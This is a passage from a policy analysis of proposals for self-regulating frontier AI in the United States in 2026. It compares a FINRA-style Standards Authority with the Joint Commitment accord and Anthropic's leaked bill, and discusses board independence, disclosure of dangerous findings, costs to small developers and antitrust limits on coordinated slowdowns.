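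On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a different kind of agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main steps. Each company would introduce strong internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked. A committee of the company's own board would review the auditor's reports.

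Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The text allows for turning the steps into law later. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Londono (2026) discussed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. Londono welcomed the accord in many respects as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

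In December the White House set dates for the commitment. The companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Because the companies will hire the auditors before the standards are due, a common standard may later require more than an auditor's contract covers. The company would then have to renegotiate the contract or accept a narrower audit.

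The Standards Authority could make these audits more useful by certifying the auditors and giving them all the same tests to run. As things stand, each company would pick its own auditor and receive the report. A report that only the company's directors read may help them fix a problem, but customers and the public can't use it to compare developers.

#### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators of AI models would need no licence under the bill. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised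 to rewrite it.

Safety advocates considered the leaked bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would certainly have given the government less power than the agency Amodei had described. The FAA can ground an aircraft in an emergency without going to court first, and an aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before the FAA certifies it. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. That might be hard after seeing the model for only a few weeks, especially if the best evidence was on the developer's computers.

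### The three designs compared

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board majority | Public governors | Independent members, according to Axios | Not reported |
| Appointment | Firms elect seven governors, and the board appoints most of the others | Not specified | Not reported |
| Funding | Mostly fees from member firms | Mostly industry | Not reported |
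| Access | Can demand records and testimony | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release, then compulsory | Would set standards for testing before release, but access terms not reported |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None specified at first, then exclusion from the US market | Not decided |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Federal, but no agency named | None |

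The missing entries may just mean that the founders had not finished negotiating, but they cover most of what an outsider would need to know before trusting a certificate from the new authority. Copying FINRA's public majority on the board would not by itself give the authority FINRA's other powers, and a board of independent experts can't inspect a model that a developer refuses to share.

### Would an independent majority be independent?

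FINRA can find plenty of people who understand finance and have no ties to brokers, but AI expertise is more concentrated. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton spent about ten years at Google and Yann LeCun spent over ten at Meta. The third, Yoshua Bengio, runs a non-profit, LawZero, and is one of the critics of Hassabis's plan. Excluding everyone who had ever worked for a large AI company would rule out many of the best candidates, but excluding only current employees would admit people who still owned millions of dollars of a developer's shares.

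A reasonable rule might require independent directors to sell any shares in AI developers, disclose research grants and wait two or three years after leaving a developer before joining the board. It should also cover the jobs they take after their term, because an academic who hopes to join OpenAI after three years on the board has a reason to avoid antagonising the company.

Who appoints the directors matters just as much. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic choose the first independent directors and those directors choose their successors, the founders' preferences could last for years. This would still be better than the Frontier Model Forum's board, which has no outside voting members. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board with a stricter design to oversee the auditors of public companies. Public companies and brokers must pay fees to support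 it, and the SEC appoints all its members. This prevents industry from choosing its own overseers but gives whoever controls the SEC a lot of influence.

Independent directors also need their own staff. If the authority borrows its testers from the developers, directors may hear only the developers' explanation of why a model failed. The proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to keep industry money out of the safety specifications would help, but would require another source of funding.

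### Keeping dangerous findings secret

Suppose the authority's testers discover that a new model can break into software used by thousands of hospitals. Publishing the details would warn the hospitals but also tip off criminals. If the testers tell only the developer, the developer may fix the model and leave the hospitals unaware that another company's model could soon do the same.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body with early access to every leading developer's models, however, would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues fear that it could become a branch of the intelligence services without the protections that normally apply to those services. But if it avoided classified subjects, the government might first learn about a dangerous ability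 from an adversary.

The public has fewer rights to information from a private body than from a government agency. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to FINRA and would not ordinarily apply to a private AI authority. The authority could at least publish the date of each test, the version tested, the broad result and whether the developer released the model anyway. It could share dangerous details with a small group of officials and the organisations that need to fix their systems, then publish more once the fixes are in place. A developer should not be able to decide alone that an embarrassing result is too dangerous to publish.

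Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify than keeping a method for attacking hospitals secret. A developer can't prepare for thresholds it can't see, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies them evenly. Fortune reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the unpublished White House framework.

### Would other countries accept its decisions?

Other governments could save money by relying on an American body's tests. Kahn compares this to medicine, where many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgement when deciding whether to allow a drug. Developers might also follow a strict American standard everywhere if the United States were a large market.

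But the FDA is a government agency, and drug companies don't sit on its board. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to treat an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. A hospital in Seoul might also care about risks the body doesn't test for, such as poor medical answers in Korean. The EU would continue to enforce its own law on general-purpose models whatever the body decided.

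Some governments are developing alternatives. According to Stan, the EU and 21 national governments asked on 22 September for international supervision of frontier AI. Three weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to develop technical practices with companies and others, which could later inform formal standards. The institute said it did not want to impose requirements on developers. The institute has three years of experience testing frontier models, so the Standards Authority could learn from it and would struggle to present itself as the only expert body.

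Other countries would find it easier to accept shared tests than American decisions. The British institute could repeat a test, compare the results and decide for itself whether a model was acceptable in Britain. The authority could also give foreign institutes seats on its technical committees, although this would make secret findings harder to protect.

Neither arrangement would cover every model. A government that builds a model for its armed forces has no need for permission to sell it in the United States. An open model would also be hard to keep out of the American market once people had copied it to thousands of computers around the world.

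### The cost to small developers

Much of the cost of passing a test is the same for every developer. If documentation, security checks and specialist staff cost $2 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 million and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that complex certification would require. Critics therefore worry that safety rules could protect the largest developers from competition.

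Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should cover most start-ups and university laboratories. The exemption depends on a model's abilities rather than its developer's size, which makes sense for safety because a small developer's model can be just as dangerous. But a small company would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor, and its larger rivals would be helping to fund the body that sets the threshold.

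FINRA reduces this problem by charging firms according to their size and letting small firms elect three governors. The Standards Authority could do both. It could also lend small developers its testing equipment, and publish its deadlines so that start-ups know how long their money has to last.

Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on critical weaknesses that appear after release, which would be harder for open-source developers. Google can update a model on its own servers overnight, but the maker of an open model can't update copies that other people have downloaded. A rule designed for products like Google's could be impossible for open developers to follow. There is also a good safety reason to test open models more thoroughly before release, because their makers can't take them back. Open-source representatives on the board could help the body tell real safety requirements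 from ones that mostly suit their competitors.

### Could the companies agree to slow down?

An AI company can lawfully decide on its own to train its next model more slowly, but competitors that agree to do so together risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to limit output are a classic violation.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a trade association could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was dangerous.

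An even closer precedent comes from the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that a joint programme on air pollution had become an agreement to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case shows why antitrust officials might be suspicious when competitors say they need to cooperate on a public danger, although AI developers would be delaying a product to make it safer, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed the pollution controls.

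The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. If they adopt a common test and each decides for itself what to do with a model that fails, they would have a good chance of defending the agreement, because courts usually weigh the benefits of standards like this against any harm to competition. An agreement not to train larger models for six months would be much riskier, because its purpose is to stop competition for that period. A standard that forbids release until certain safeguards are working falls somewhere in between.

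Government supervision could leave a self-regulatory body much better protected from antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let an antitrust case proceed against the exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. A body under a federal agency with express power to order a slowdown would therefore be better protected than the Standards Authority as reported.

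Companies need a statute to exempt them from antitrust law, even if a president approves of what they are doing. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the price-fixing convictions of oil companies that had argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Joint Commitment would probably not protect AI companies either if they used it to agree on a pause.

The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement under antitrust law. Even if it said no, customers or competitors could still sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which the law defines broadly, and gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence in antitrust cases. Congress could also write an exemption for AI safety, with a time limit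 and a public record of each decision to use it.

Even if a slowdown were lawful, a company could secretly keep training a model while its competitors waited, so inspectors would have to examine how it used its computers. Companies that had not joined could take customers from those that had, and foreign developers would be hard to include. Hassabis's essay doesn't explain who would vote to start a slowdown, how long it could last or what would end it.

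### Voluntary first, compulsory later?

Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" for making them mandatory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. Hassabis agrees that the reviews should eventually be mandatory, but only once the tests have become effective and robust. Developers would help design the tests and could keep finding reasons to improve them, so this condition might never be met.

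Other critics reject self-regulation more completely. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "not viable" and said it would inevitably create conflicts of interest. Bill Gates has said it is not enough for AI. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the Joint Commitment that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce AI's harms. On this view, improving the board's membership would not change the companies' main financial incentives.

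Hassabis's supporters answer that a private body can update its tests faster than Congress can pass a law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought the idea better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Support from so many competitors would help a new body get started, but it may also mean that none of them expected the rules to burden them much. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept.

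The speed argument is strongest for the tests, which may need to change every few months. It is weaker for basic rules about access, appointments and penalties, which can last for years and which Congress can write. A law could require frontier developers to submit to testing and leave the choice of tests to a supervised private body, much as securities law does with FINRA.

Without a law, the founders could commit themselves in the authority's charter. They could set a date after which every member must submit its models for testing, give the independent directors sole power to postpone that date, and require the authority to announce when a member refuses or releases a model that has failed. Members could also sign contracts that let the authority fine them. These contracts would bind only the companies that signed, but outsiders could see whether a company that had asked for compulsory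 testing was willing to accept it before Congress required it.
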